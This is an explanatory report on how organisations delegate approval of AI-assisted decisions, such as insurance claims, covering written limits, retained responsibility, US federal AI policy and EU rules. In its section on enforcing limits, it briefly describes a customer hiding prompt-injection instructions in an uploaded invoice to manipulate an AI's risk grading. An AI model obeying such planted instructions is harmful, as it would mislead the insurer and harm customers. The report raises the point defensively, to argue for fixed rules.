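# Delegating approval of AI-assisted decisions: written limits and retained responsibility

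## What is passed down and what stays with the senior approver

Delegation of approval means that someone with authority to make decisions for an organisation lets a subordinate make some of them, within stated limits. Governments, banks, hospitals and insurers all depend on it, because their most senior people are responsible for far more decisions than they have time to read. In an AI-assisted decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies a recommendation, a score or a draft, and a person has authority to approve, change or refuse it. Insurance claims are a common example. When the trade magazine Insurance Times surveyed 250 professionals in the third quarter of 2025, 38% were using AI in the claims process and another 38% were testing it.

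An insurer's head of claims, for example, may settle any claim up to £250,000. The insurer has installed an AI system that reads each new claim, compares it with the policy and recommends paying in full, paying less, refusing or investigating. The head of claims cannot read every recommendation carefully, so the insurer wants its team leaders to approve most of them. She is the senior approver, the person who holds the original authority, and each team leader is a delegate.

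The insurer is hypothetical, but its division of labour is common. Allianz, the German insurance group, describes an AI assistant for motor and property claims that summarises the file, highlights discrepancies and suggests next steps before a claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents that prepare a simple claim, from the coverage check to fraud detection, and a human who decides on the payout.

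### Authority, checking, responsibility and liability

Suppose the head of claims now signs a letter that lets the team leaders approve smaller claims. Her colleagues will probably say she has "handed over" those claims. That phrase could refer to authority, the task of checking, responsibility for oversight, or legal liability, and transferring one of these does not transfer the others.

Authority is the right to make or approve a decision on the organisation's behalf, and it can be passed down. A team leader who holds it can bind the company to a £5,000 settlement without asking anyone, but the head of claims keeps it as well. Willis's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, a 1943 article that lawyers still use, quotes an English judge's view that a person who delegates a power does not part with it. *Public Law Essentials*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, describes the same position under Australian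 statute, where the delegating authority can still exercise the power when it needs to. So the head of claims may still settle a £5,000 claim herself, or take one back from a team leader who cannot handle it.

Checking means opening the file, reading the evidence and asking whether the recommendation fits it. It can be delegated even more freely than authority, since a junior handler with no right to settle anything can do the reading for someone who has that right. But authority can also be delegated without checking. A team leader who clicks "approve" on two hundred recommendations in an afternoon has used his authority but may not have checked anything. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that a public body defending an AI-assisted decision might have to show that a human exercised meaningful rather than token oversight, had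 the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. He was discussing government, but the conditions suit a claims office well enough. A signed letter can give someone authority at once, but it doesn't give them the competence or the time to look at the data.

Responsibility for oversight stays with the senior approver. The clearest statement of this is in the Scottish Government's *Scottish Public Finance Manual*. An Accountable Officer is the official who answers to the Scottish Parliament for a public body's spending. The officer may delegate authority, but the officer's responsibilities "cannot be delegated or shared". In the model letter in the Scottish Government's *Annex C*, the officer first declares that she is "personally answerable" to Parliament, then sets out what the director below her may do and asks for a signed certificate about the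 director's internal controls.

The word "responsibility" causes confusion here, because the same manual also tells organisations to delegate "responsibility for" making plans and running controls. Both statements can be true. The director takes on duties and answers to those above him for them, but the officer's duty to Parliament does not shrink. Likewise, a careless team leader in the claims office answers to the head of claims, who in turn answers to the chief executive and the board for choosing him, for the limits she set and for how closely she watched the results. Her retained responsibility is this continuing duty to oversee and to answer.

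Legal liability concerns who must face the court, or pay, when a decision turns out to be wrong. A policyholder's contract is with the insurer. If a team leader wrongly refuses a valid claim, the policyholder sues the company, and no internal letter between the head of claims and her staff changes that. (Some regimes add personal consequences for executives, the UK's Senior Managers Regime among them.)

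In negligence claims against England's National Health Service (NHS), the person who decides can work for a different body from the one that is liable. NHS Resolution is the public body that manages these claims for hospitals. The University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Who are NHS Resolution?* explains that the hospital body remains the legal defendant even though NHS Resolution handles the claim and meets the cost. Under a framework agreement that the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) published in April 2026, the chief executive of NHS Resolution is personally responsible for safeguarding the public money in his or her charge, within limits set by a delegation letter, and the Secretary of State is accountable to Parliament for the whole. One settlement can therefore involve a separate defendant, claims handler, responsible official and accountable minister.

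A senior approver can delegate authority and the task of checking. The delegate then has duties of his own, but the senior approver keeps hers, and liability stays where contract and statute put it.

### Approving a system and approving a case

Before any team leader sees a recommendation, someone has to give a system approval, which allows the insurer to use this AI system on claims. When the team leader later accepts the recommendation to pay Mrs Jones £3,200 for her kitchen ceiling, he gives a case approval. People confuse the two. Some treat the system approval as if it cleared every later recommendation, and others assume that the system must be sound because a person signs off each case.

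The second assumption does not hold under Canada's federal rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision as partially automated whenever a system gives the officer a recommendation, score or summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. The department must then complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a structured review of how the system could affect people, for the system as a whole rather than for each file. The department must renew the assessment after a significant change, such as an upgrade to the system's analytical capabilities or its use on a different population of clients. Routine retraining does not count if it leaves those capabilities largely unchanged.

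The directive binds only government departments, but its reasoning also applies to other organisations. If the insurer approved its system for motor claims and a manager then used it for house fire claims, nobody would have approved that use, even though every claim still had a human approver and no team leader's limit had changed.

The two approvals also rest on different evidence. A team leader sees one claim at a time, so he may not notice if the system slightly undervalues the claims of one group of customers. Sales similarly argues that bias in opaque government systems can be very hard to detect until they have produced enough decisions for a pattern to appear. Only someone who reviews results in bulk, before and after launch, can find such a pattern, but that person doesn't know the details of individual claims, such as the facts about Mrs Jones's ceiling.

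Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company's own account, describes both approvals at one insurer. Allianz registers every AI use early and assesses its risks at each stage, from the first idea to the system's retirement. For small food-spoilage claims in Australia, AI agents do most of the work, but the system passes possible rejections to experienced handlers. Allianz goes further in German pet insurance, where fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025. No person gives a case approval for those claims, so Allianz has to rely entirely on the system approval and the monitoring that follows it.

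An organisation can delegate either kind of approval, but each needs different limits. Limits on money, type of claim and outcome suit case approvals. For example, a team leader might be allowed to approve payments but not refusals. A limit on money is of little use for system approvals, which are better limited by the system's purpose, the people it affects, its version and its risk level, meaning a grade for how severe, likely and reversible the possible harm is. The insurer's board might let its head of data approve a tool that sorts incoming post, but keep for itself the approval of any system that recommends refusing claims. The head of claims' £250,000 authority does not entitle her to approve the AI system.

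### The maxim against sub-delegation

The legal maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* means that a delegate may not delegate further. It comes mainly from the law of principals and agents, and courts extended it to officials who hold powers under statute. Part of the reasoning is that whoever chose the delegate presumably did so for some ability she has, and might not have trusted the person to whom she would pass the decision.

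Willis insisted that the maxim is only a guide to reading a statute. A court reads the word "personally" into the statute after the name of the office-holder unless the statute's language, scope or object indicates otherwise, and he thought that slight indications were often enough to displace that reading. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, Authorisations and the Carltona Principle* (2022) takes the same approach. The drafting advice in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Delegations* (2025) also adopts it, at least as a starting point, advising that a delegate generally cannot pass the power on.

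In the claims office, this means a team leader who goes on holiday should not let a handler approve decisions in his place unless the head of claims has allowed it, because that is sub-delegation. Permission is easy to give. In the Scottish Government's model letter, the officer expects directors to delegate many duties to their deputies and requires them to document this fully.

Willis also distinguished approving from delegating, and his example fits a busy claims office uncomfortably well. Certain local authorities had a statutory duty to approve what their officers did. An authority that let its officers decide alone, and asked only for a quarterly count of cases, had delegated its power and had not approved their decisions. An authority that ratified a particular decision afterwards had approved it, even if it made no inquiry. The second result is unsatisfying, and Sales is stricter.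 His examples of improper delegation include a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice.

### Carltona, and acting in someone else's name

Ministers have too many statutory powers to exercise each one in person. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Wartime regulations allowed the Commissioners of Works to take possession of land if it appeared to them necessary or expedient. An official called Morse signed the notice requisitioning Carltona's premises. The Commissioners never met as a body, and the company argued that the requisition was invalid because the Commissioners had never considered it.

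Lord Greene rejected the argument in a passage that Molot (1994) reprints in *The Carltona Doctrine and the Recent Amendments to the Interpretation Act*. He said that ministers have too many functions to attend to them all, and that an official's decision "is, of course, the decision of the minister", who answers to Parliament for it. Greene added that a minister who gave an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for that choice too. Herbert Morrison, then Home Secretary, had taken the same position in the House of Commons that January, when a member complained that the government was withholding an official's name. Hansard (1943) records his reply that the minister is responsible to Parliament and should take responsibility if his officers do wrong.

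As Molot explains, Morse acted as the minister under *Carltona*, not as a delegate. An official in that position signs "for and on behalf of" the minister, and in law there is only one decision-maker. A delegate, by contrast, receives the power itself and exercises it independently, in his own name.

The head of claims has a similar choice, although she does not answer to Parliament. If the team leaders act in her name, every approval is her decision, and she cannot disown a bad one. If they are delegates, each approval is the team leader's own decision, within a smaller limit, and she answers for how she chose him, set his limit and supervised him. Delegation leaves a better record of who made each decision.

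According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, a person who delegates a discretion under Australian statutes can often give general directions but usually cannot dictate the result in a particular case. No such rule stops a private insurer's head of claims from overruling a team leader. But if she tells him what to do with a claim, she has decided it, and the file should record her as the decision-maker.

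The AI system fits neither arrangement. Sales warns against assuming that *Carltona* extends from officials to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a human permits "delegation" to a machine. Parliament can legislate otherwise. According to *Good decision making*, in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the Social Security Act 1998 permits the use of computers to make benefit decisions but presumes that humans are responsible for operating them. Private insurers have more freedom, as the German pet claims show. In the claims office described here, people hold the authority and the system makes recommendations.

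### How far should it go?

The main disagreements concern different parts of a delegation. On authority, some would pass it down to the lowest level that can judge the case well, since the team leader knows the file and the head of claims does not. Others would reserve the gravest approvals for named senior people, however able their juniors are. The law sometimes does the same. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention without trial in the 1970s, because the Secretary of State had not personally considered the order that detained him. The court relied on the wording of the legislation and on how momentous the power was.

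Another view is that the senior manager should be free to delegate widely but be held personally answerable for how the arrangement works. Sceptics of human approval doubt that a team leader's sign-off makes anyone much safer, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some would therefore have a second AI system review each recommendation first, and have people check only the cases it flags.

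## How a written delegation sets scope, risk, money and reporting limits

Someone has to write down where approval authority stops, however far down an organisation delegates it. The head of claims could write one line: "Team leaders may approve settlements that the AI system recommends, up to £25,000." That line does not settle whether a team leader may refuse a claim, whether he may approve three payments of £20,000 for the same burst pipe, whether the permission still applies to a new version of the AI system, or who decides while he is in hospital. A full written delegation settles these points in advance.

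### The contracting officer's warrant

Government purchasing offers a well-developed model. In the United States, a contracting officer can commit the federal government to a contract, and the certificate that gives her this power is commonly called a warrant. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council recently rewrote the rules for warrants in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing. Under the council's *FAR Overhaul*, only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. The official who appoints one must use a standard certificate, write on it any limit that law or regulation does not already impose, and keep a copy. The officer must also receive clear written instructions about what she can and cannot do.

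A contracting officer often appoints a representative to monitor the contractor's work, and her letter to the representative is closer to what a team leader needs. She must specify in the letter how far the representative may act for her and for how long, and state that the representative cannot pass the authority on and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. The contractor gets a copy. The representative has no authority to change the contract's price, quality, quantity or delivery terms.

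The ban on passing authority on has to be explicit, because under the FAR every authority is delegable unless the text states otherwise. This is the opposite of the presumption in the maxim that Willis discussed.

An agreement does not bind the government if the official who made it lacked the authority to do so. A senior official can ratify it (approve it afterwards), but only under certain conditions, including that the government received some benefit, the price is fair, and the money was available when the official made the commitment. A private insurer has less protection. If a team leader with a £25,000 limit writes to a customer offering £40,000, the company may well have to honour the offer, since the customer had no way of knowing about the limit. The insurer therefore has even more reason than the government to stop an unauthorised offer before it goes out.

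Agencies already use the new FAR text, although it is not yet a final rule. The FAR Council first issued it as a model "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from the codified regulation across many contracts. Virtually all agencies adopted these deviations, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, instructs its contracting officers to follow the new text instead of the codified one. The Council formally proposed the change on 23 June 2026 without giving a date for the final rule. Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported on 1 October that the overhaul was still under way. The new text moves the warrant rules from sections 1.602 and 1.603, the numbers used in older guides, to 1.402 and 1.403, according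 to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 1 Crosswalk*.

### Holder, scope and AI system

A delegation has to identify who holds it. If the head of claims writes only "team leaders", a newly promoted team leader gets the authority before anyone has checked whether they can do the work, and an auditor may struggle to work out who held it on a given day. Naming individuals avoids both problems, but the document goes out of date whenever someone leaves. A workable compromise is to delegate to a post and attach a dated list of the people who have qualified to use its authority.

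The head of claims then lists the categories of decision that she is delegating. It is safer to list what is included and have everything else referred up. Otherwise, when the insurer starts to sell cover for holiday homes, somebody will assume that "household claims" includes them. She should list outcomes as well as types of claim, because an overpayment costs the insurer money, while a wrongful refusal can leave a customer unable to repair her house. She can also exclude particular decisions from a delegated category. Refusing a claim on suspicion of fraud is an obvious one to exclude, because a mistake there amounts to accusing an honest customer of lying.

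The head of claims also needs to name the AI system, its version and its permitted use, so that team leaders don't approve recommendations from software nobody has tested on these claims. Suppliers update their products often, so the delegation shouldn't lapse at every small correction. The Canadian distinction between routine retraining and a significant change in capabilities would work here too. Before a supplier makes a significant change, she should get the new version cleared and amend the delegation. If she waits until after the switch, she will have to approve every claim herself.

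### Risk and money

A money limit caps what the insurer could lose on a decision, but not the harm the customer could suffer, so the delegation also needs a risk level. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose that organisations first identify how an AI use could affect people, then assess its risk, and then choose the form of human oversight. For medium-risk and high-risk uses, they would have people take part in the decisions as the system produces them. For low-risk uses, they would have people monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong.

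They grade the AI use as a whole. A claims office also has to grade individual decisions, because the same system will handle claims for a cracked window and for a house the family cannot live in. The head of claims should write down the facts that make a claim high risk, such as a customer who is ill or a home without heating. If she leaves the term undefined, a team leader under pressure can call almost any claim medium risk and keep it rather than escalate it.

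The single-case limit stops one bad judgement from costing more than the organisation is prepared to lose at that level. It works only if everyone counts the amount in the same way. In the FAR, a dollar threshold normally means the final expected value of the whole purchase, including every option to buy more later, so a contracting officer cannot bring a large contract under a threshold by counting only the first year. An insurer can similarly count everything the customer has claimed, or the company has paid, for the same event. Three payments of £20,000 for one burst pipe then count as £60,000. Counting the amount claimed also brings refusals under the limit. If the limit covered only payments, a team leader could refuse a £200,000 claim alone, because the insurer pays nothing at the time.

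A total limit restricts how much a delegate can approve in a week or a month, including losses that build up from claims within the single-case limits. It should probably cap the number of claims as well as their value. Two hundred claims of £500 come to only £100,000, so a high weekly limit on value would not stop a team leader from approving them all without reading them.

The head of claims cannot set any of these limits wider than her own. Her authority from the board stops at £250,000 a claim, so she cannot give a team leader a £300,000 limit, even in writing. Otherwise, any manager could escape her own limit by delegating a larger one to a subordinate and asking him to sign. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for a body that develops digital identity standards, call this narrowing of authority "attenuation". They recommend giving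 a delegate only the minimum scope that the purpose requires.

She needs to add up the team leaders' limits before she signs their letters. Suppose the board lets her approve £1 million of claims a week and she gives eight team leaders £150,000 each. Each limit is well below hers, but together they come to £1.2 million, which is more than she can approve.

### Escalation, reports, absence and expiry

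Escalation conditions cover problems that the head of claims cannot express as a number. For example, the team leader may know the customer, a solicitor's letter may have arrived, or the AI system may have failed to read a document. Without these conditions, a team leader who is uneasy about a claim within his limits has no obvious place to send it and may worry that asking for help will look like weakness.

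Reports keep the senior approver informed about decisions she no longer makes. The head of claims would learn very little from a bare count of cases, like the quarterly one in Willis's example. She needs to know how often the team leader changed or refused a recommendation, which claims he sent up and which complaints succeeded. She should also read a sample of the files, because if he agreed with all 240 recommendations in a month, the figures alone would not show whether the software was excellent or he had stopped reading the claims.

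Rules on sub-delegation and absence belong together because people are most tempted to pass on authority informally when they go on holiday. If the delegation forbids sub-delegation and provides no cover, a team leader will eventually lend someone his password. The head of claims should name a deputy for him in advance, require her to complete the same training, and make the two share one weekly total, since separate totals could double the team's authority while he is away.

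Staff, products and software change, so an expiry date makes the head of claims decide again whether a delegation's limits still make sense. If a problem can't wait until then, the head of claims can withdraw the delegation. Under the new FAR text, agency heads end a contracting officer's appointment by letter, unless the certificate provides for automatic termination. They may do so for reasons such as reassignment or unsatisfactory performance, but not retroactively. Likewise, settlements that a team leader made before losing his authority should stand, because the customers dealt with someone who was authorized to decide. The head of claims may still want to review those settlements.

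### Sorting decisions by ambiguity as well as risk

Two claims can carry the same risk and cost the same amount, yet one may be much harder to judge. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts decisions by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer. Its matrix, published by the Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The paper illustrates the matrix with One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that in early 2026 was operating more than fifty AI agents, which are systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement.

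| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a human process owner monitors patterns | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set guardrails; people monitor it and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI work out the problem together; people judge the results | Generating ideas for a campaign |
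| Strategic | High | High | People frame the problem and lead; AI supplies analysis | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One New Zealand's leaders began with the constraint that the company could never get a price wrong for a customer. They used this to decide which customer interactions to automate and which needed a person. They introduce AI agents to small groups of customers before extending them to more, and the agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app.

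No agent goes live without a named business owner who is accountable for its results. The chief financial officer was the owner of an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader in the AI and data team developed it and managed it day to day. In this report's terms, the chief financial officer delegated much of the checking and kept responsibility for oversight.

The matrix could improve the claims delegation. Under a money limit alone, two £20,000 claims for damp would be handled the same way, even if one had photographs of a roof that came off in a storm and the other concerned a wall that may have been leaking for years. The head of claims could also require handlers to escalate any claim on which two competent handlers might reasonably disagree.

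The matrix is more permissive about risk than the delegation described here. It allows a company to automate high-risk decisions heavily if they are well defined, so a great deal depends on who judges whether they are. Sebastian and colleagues relied on executives' accounts and on material that One New Zealand approved, and they did not compare error rates at companies with and without the matrix. The matrix is a sensible way to sort decisions, but this evidence does not show how many mistakes it prevents.

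One New Zealand's experience also supports giving delegations an expiry date. Its marketing teams first used agents to help create content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. Sebastian and colleagues see this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions. Any limits a manager had set when delegating approval for the early work would no longer fit.

### When the limits point in different directions

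Suppose a burst pipe has ruined a boiler in January. The customer is 84 and lives alone, the repair costs £900, and the AI system recommends refusing the claim because the boiler was already worn out. The amount is far below the team leader's money limit, but the risk level means someone more senior must decide it. A week in a freezing house could cause her lasting harm, even if the insurer then reversed the refusal.

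The risk level prevails here because a delegate must meet *every* limit. Being far below one limit does not earn him room on another. If the insurer instead added up points for money and risk, the low cost of the boiler would offset the danger to the customer, and the claim might stay where it was. The rule works as a short procedure:

1. Confirm that the delegation is in force today and that the person deciding is its holder or the named deputy.
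2. Check the type of claim, the proposed outcome and the version of the AI system against the delegation.
3. Grade the risk from the written definitions, without regard to the amount.
4. Work out the full value of the claim and compare it with the single-case limit. Then add it to the claims already decided that week and compare the sum with the total limit.
5. Look for any escalation condition.
6. If the claim passes every check, the delegate may decide it. If it fails any check, send it to the most junior person whose own authority covers all the points on which it failed, and record the reason.

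Sometimes a claim falls outside the limits on points that different people have authority to resolve. If the recommendation came from an untested version of the software, the head of claims can still decide the claim, but she cannot approve the software. She should set the recommendation aside and decide from the file. She also needs a deadline for escalated claims, because escalating the boiler claim does not help the customer if it then waits a fortnight.

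### What the delegate needs besides the document

Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act (official text on EUR-Lex) requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An experienced surveyor who has never seen how the system goes wrong still needs training, and a well-trained clerk needs the authority to overrule it.

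Article 26(2) does not yet apply. Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims. The head of claims would therefore probably fall outside Article 26(2) even if her company were in the EU, but she could still use the article as a checklist.

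Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign people to oversight deliberately, train them, and give them time and clear tasks. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

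In their hospital example, radiologists or emergency doctors review the AI system's findings on individual brain scans, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the system's performance over time. A team leader in the claims office, like the doctors who review scans, sees individual cases, so someone else has to monitor the system's overall results.

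The FAR requires a contracting officer's representative to be certified and to stay certified. An insurer could copy this by making the delegation depend on a yearly test. Team leaders would work through old claims, some with wrong recommendations, and anyone who missed too many of the errors would lose the authority until they passed.

### Enforcing limits at the moment of approval

People forget limits, especially on busy days, but claims software can check them whenever someone clicks "approve". Bucci and Lu distinguish between writing a rule, checking whether an action satisfies it, and blocking the action if it does not. An organisation that has entered its rules into a system may wrongly assume the system will enforce them.

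Bucci and Lu recommend checking a person's authority when they act, since the head of claims may have withdrawn it after the person logged in that morning. If the software cannot complete the check, perhaps because the network is down, it should refuse the approval. This is the right default, but claims will pile up during an outage, so the insurer needs a manual way to handle urgent ones. Bucci and Lu also concede that a withdrawal and an approval can happen at the same instant. The insurer should decide beforehand whether a payment already in progress goes through.

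*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, reaches a similar position on AI agents. It favours authorising each action separately over giving an agent broad permission at the start. It also discusses the danger of a "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The claims office's payment program could easily be one. It serves everybody, so it can presumably pay any amount up to the head of claims' £250,000 limit. The program has to check the limit of the person approving the payment, because if it checks only its own permission, a team leader with a £25,000 limit can send out £40,000.

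Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved gaps in agent authorisation. Software can check a single-case limit from one claim, but to check a total limit it needs an accurate running total. Suppose a team leader has £10,000 left for the week, and he and his deputy each open a claim for £8,000 at the same time. Both screens show enough money, but if both approvals go through, they exceed the limit by £6,000. A single claims system can easily prevent this by reserving the money as soon as either of them begins to approve. This is much harder when payments pass through several systems that do not share a total.

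A program cannot reliably check some limits, such as one that applies when a team leader feels uneasy about a claim. Risk grades need particular care if the AI system assigns them, because an error in the grade then also affects who sees the claim. A dishonest customer might exploit this through prompt injection, such as by hiding instructions to the AI in an uploaded invoice. A safer design uses fixed rules to set a minimum grade from facts such as the customer's age and whether the house has heating. The team leader can raise that grade but not lower it.

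### The claims delegation filled in

The head of claims can now replace her one-line letter. The names and figures below are illustrative.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder | Peter Hughes, team leader, household claims, Leeds |
| Given by | The head of claims, whose own limit is £250,000 a claim |
| Included | Paying, reducing or refusing household claims for water, storm, theft and accidental damage |
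| Excluded | Refusing or reducing a claim on suspicion of fraud |
| AI system | The household claims system, version 4.2 |
| Risk level | Low and medium only. A claim is high risk if a mistake could injure someone, leave a customer without a safe and heated home, or destroy something irreplaceable |
| Single-case limit | £25,000, counting everything claimed or paid for the same event |
| Weekly total | Claims worth £150,000 in all, or 60 claims, whichever he reaches first |
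| Escalation | Any sign of fraud, a personal connection with the customer, a threat of legal action, or serious doubt about the answer |
| Report | Monthly: claims decided, recommendations changed, claims sent up, complaints upheld |
| Sub-delegation | None |
| Absence | Susan Clarke, who shares the same weekly total |
| Condition | Hughes and Clarke have both passed the test on version 4.2 |
| Expiry and withdrawal | Runs from 4 January to 30 June 2027; the head of claims may withdraw it at once in writing |

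Fraud appears under both exclusions and escalation because the exclusion alone would leave Hughes free to *pay* a suspicious claim just to close it.

By the morning of Thursday 14 January, Hughes has decided 33 claims that week, worth £128,000. His first file is Mrs Jones's £3,200 claim for her kitchen ceiling. The AI system recommends paying in full, the risk is low, and the claim would take his weekly total to £131,200. He reads the plumber's report, agrees with the recommendation and approves the payment himself.

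The next claim, for a £900 boiler, is a water claim from the right version of the system and well within both money limits, but the customer's age and lack of heating make it high risk. Hughes sends it to the head of claims and marks it for a same-day decision.

He then opens an £18,000 claim for stolen jewellery. The system recommends refusal because the date on a receipt appears to have been altered. The claim is medium risk and would bring his weekly total to £149,200, just inside the limit. He must still escalate it to the head of claims, because he may not refuse it on suspicion of fraud and the suspect receipt is itself an escalation condition. She can order an investigation before she decides.

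The last claim is for £22,000 of storm damage to a roof, with clear photographs and a recommendation to pay. Hughes has no doubts about it, and the amount is below £25,000. The boiler and jewellery claims do not count towards his total because he did not decide them, but approving the roof claim would still raise that total from £131,200 to £153,200, above the £150,000 limit. He therefore has to refer it to the head of claims as well. If he had opened it before Mrs Jones's file, he could have approved it, bringing his total to exactly £150,000, and her ceiling claim would have gone to the head of claims instead.

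## The view that authority should go to the lowest suitable level

Supporters of delegation want authority to go to the most junior person who can judge the decision well, because senior managers don't have time to make every decision themselves. For example, eight team leaders who each decide 60 household claims a week decide 480 in total. At ten minutes a claim, the head of claims would need 80 hours to read them all herself. If she managed 200 a week, 1,120 customers would be waiting after four weeks.

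They also argue that this person often knows more. A team leader has read the plumber's report and may have spoken to Mrs Jones about her ceiling, while the head of claims would probably see a summary. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes the same problem in firms. Owners have the formal authority to decide how to spend the company's money, but division managers and other employees often know better which investments will be profitable.

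Senior managers' attention is scarce too. A manager who has to sign everything will sign much of it unread, and those signatures add delay but no scrutiny. If she delegates the ordinary claims, she has time to handle the case of the 84-year-old with no heating, read a sample of files, and consider whether the limits still make sense.

Attention can also be scarce at lower levels, however. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a person checking AI's work, because the department no longer had the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI tools do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. If an insurer has cut its team leaders, its head of claims cannot solve the shortage of attention by delegating to them.

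### The US federal policy

The United States government has made this view official policy for approving AI systems. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. In it, the office's director, Vought (2025), tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify, assess, reduce and accept the risks of an AI use. When the White House (2025) announced the policy, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had been slow to adopt AI because of "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing processes.

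The policy covers the approval of AI systems, not decisions in individual cases. Vought does not set a rank for the official who accepts the risk, but in a footnote he encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. For a benefits system, that could be the manager of the benefits programme. She knows which applicants struggle with the forms and how a wrong refusal affects them, although she may know little about machine learning. Her acceptance of the risk does not replace the separate security authorisation that federal information systems need.

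Vought also writes that agency heads must be able to "delegate responsibilities and accountability for risk acceptance", but he adds that all officials keep the responsibilities that other laws and policies give them. The sensible reading is that the programme manager becomes answerable for the risk she accepts, while the agency head remains answerable for the agency. Without that addition, the quoted phrase would seem to contradict the Scottish rule that an Accountable Officer cannot delegate or share responsibility.

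### What has to happen before the signature

The strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's civil rights, health, job or access to government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

For a high-impact use, the Executive Office of the President requires the agency to test the system before launch and to complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment for gaps. The agency must record any reviewer comments and show them to the official who will accept the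 risk and sign.

This sequence answers the objection that a programme manager may not understand the technology, because she hears from a reviewer who has looked for problems and has no project to defend. The reviewer has no veto, so the manager can still approve over the reviewer's objections, but she can't claim afterwards that she wasn't told of them.

After she signs, the agency must still monitor the system, train the people who use it, provide suitable human oversight and give those affected a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. It must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of these requirements, but only if the agency's Chief AI Officer, the senior official who coordinates its use of AI, certifies that they may go ahead.

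### The power to waive the safeguards

The policy of delegating down has one important exception. A Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system, and Vought forbids the officer to delegate that power. To grant a waiver, the officer must find in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

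The distinction is reasonable. A programme manager who accepts a risk works within rules that somebody else set, much as Peter Hughes does when he settles a claim below £25,000. Someone who waives a safeguard changes the rules for that system. If programme managers could waive safeguards themselves, any of them could skip the independent review whenever it might delay a launch.

The previous administration kept more power at the top. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), an OMB memorandum known as M-24-10, also gave Chief AI Officers a waiver power that they could not delegate, but it reserved a second decision for them as well. Both memoranda list types of AI use that agencies must presume to be risky, such as screening job applicants. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a system on the list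 did not meet the definition of a risky use, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, lets "an appropriate agency official" decide that a system isn't high-impact and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision, but has to send it to OMB only if asked. This may be a larger delegation than letting an official accept the risk of a high-impact system, because it avoids the testing, assessment and independent review that must come before accepting that risk.

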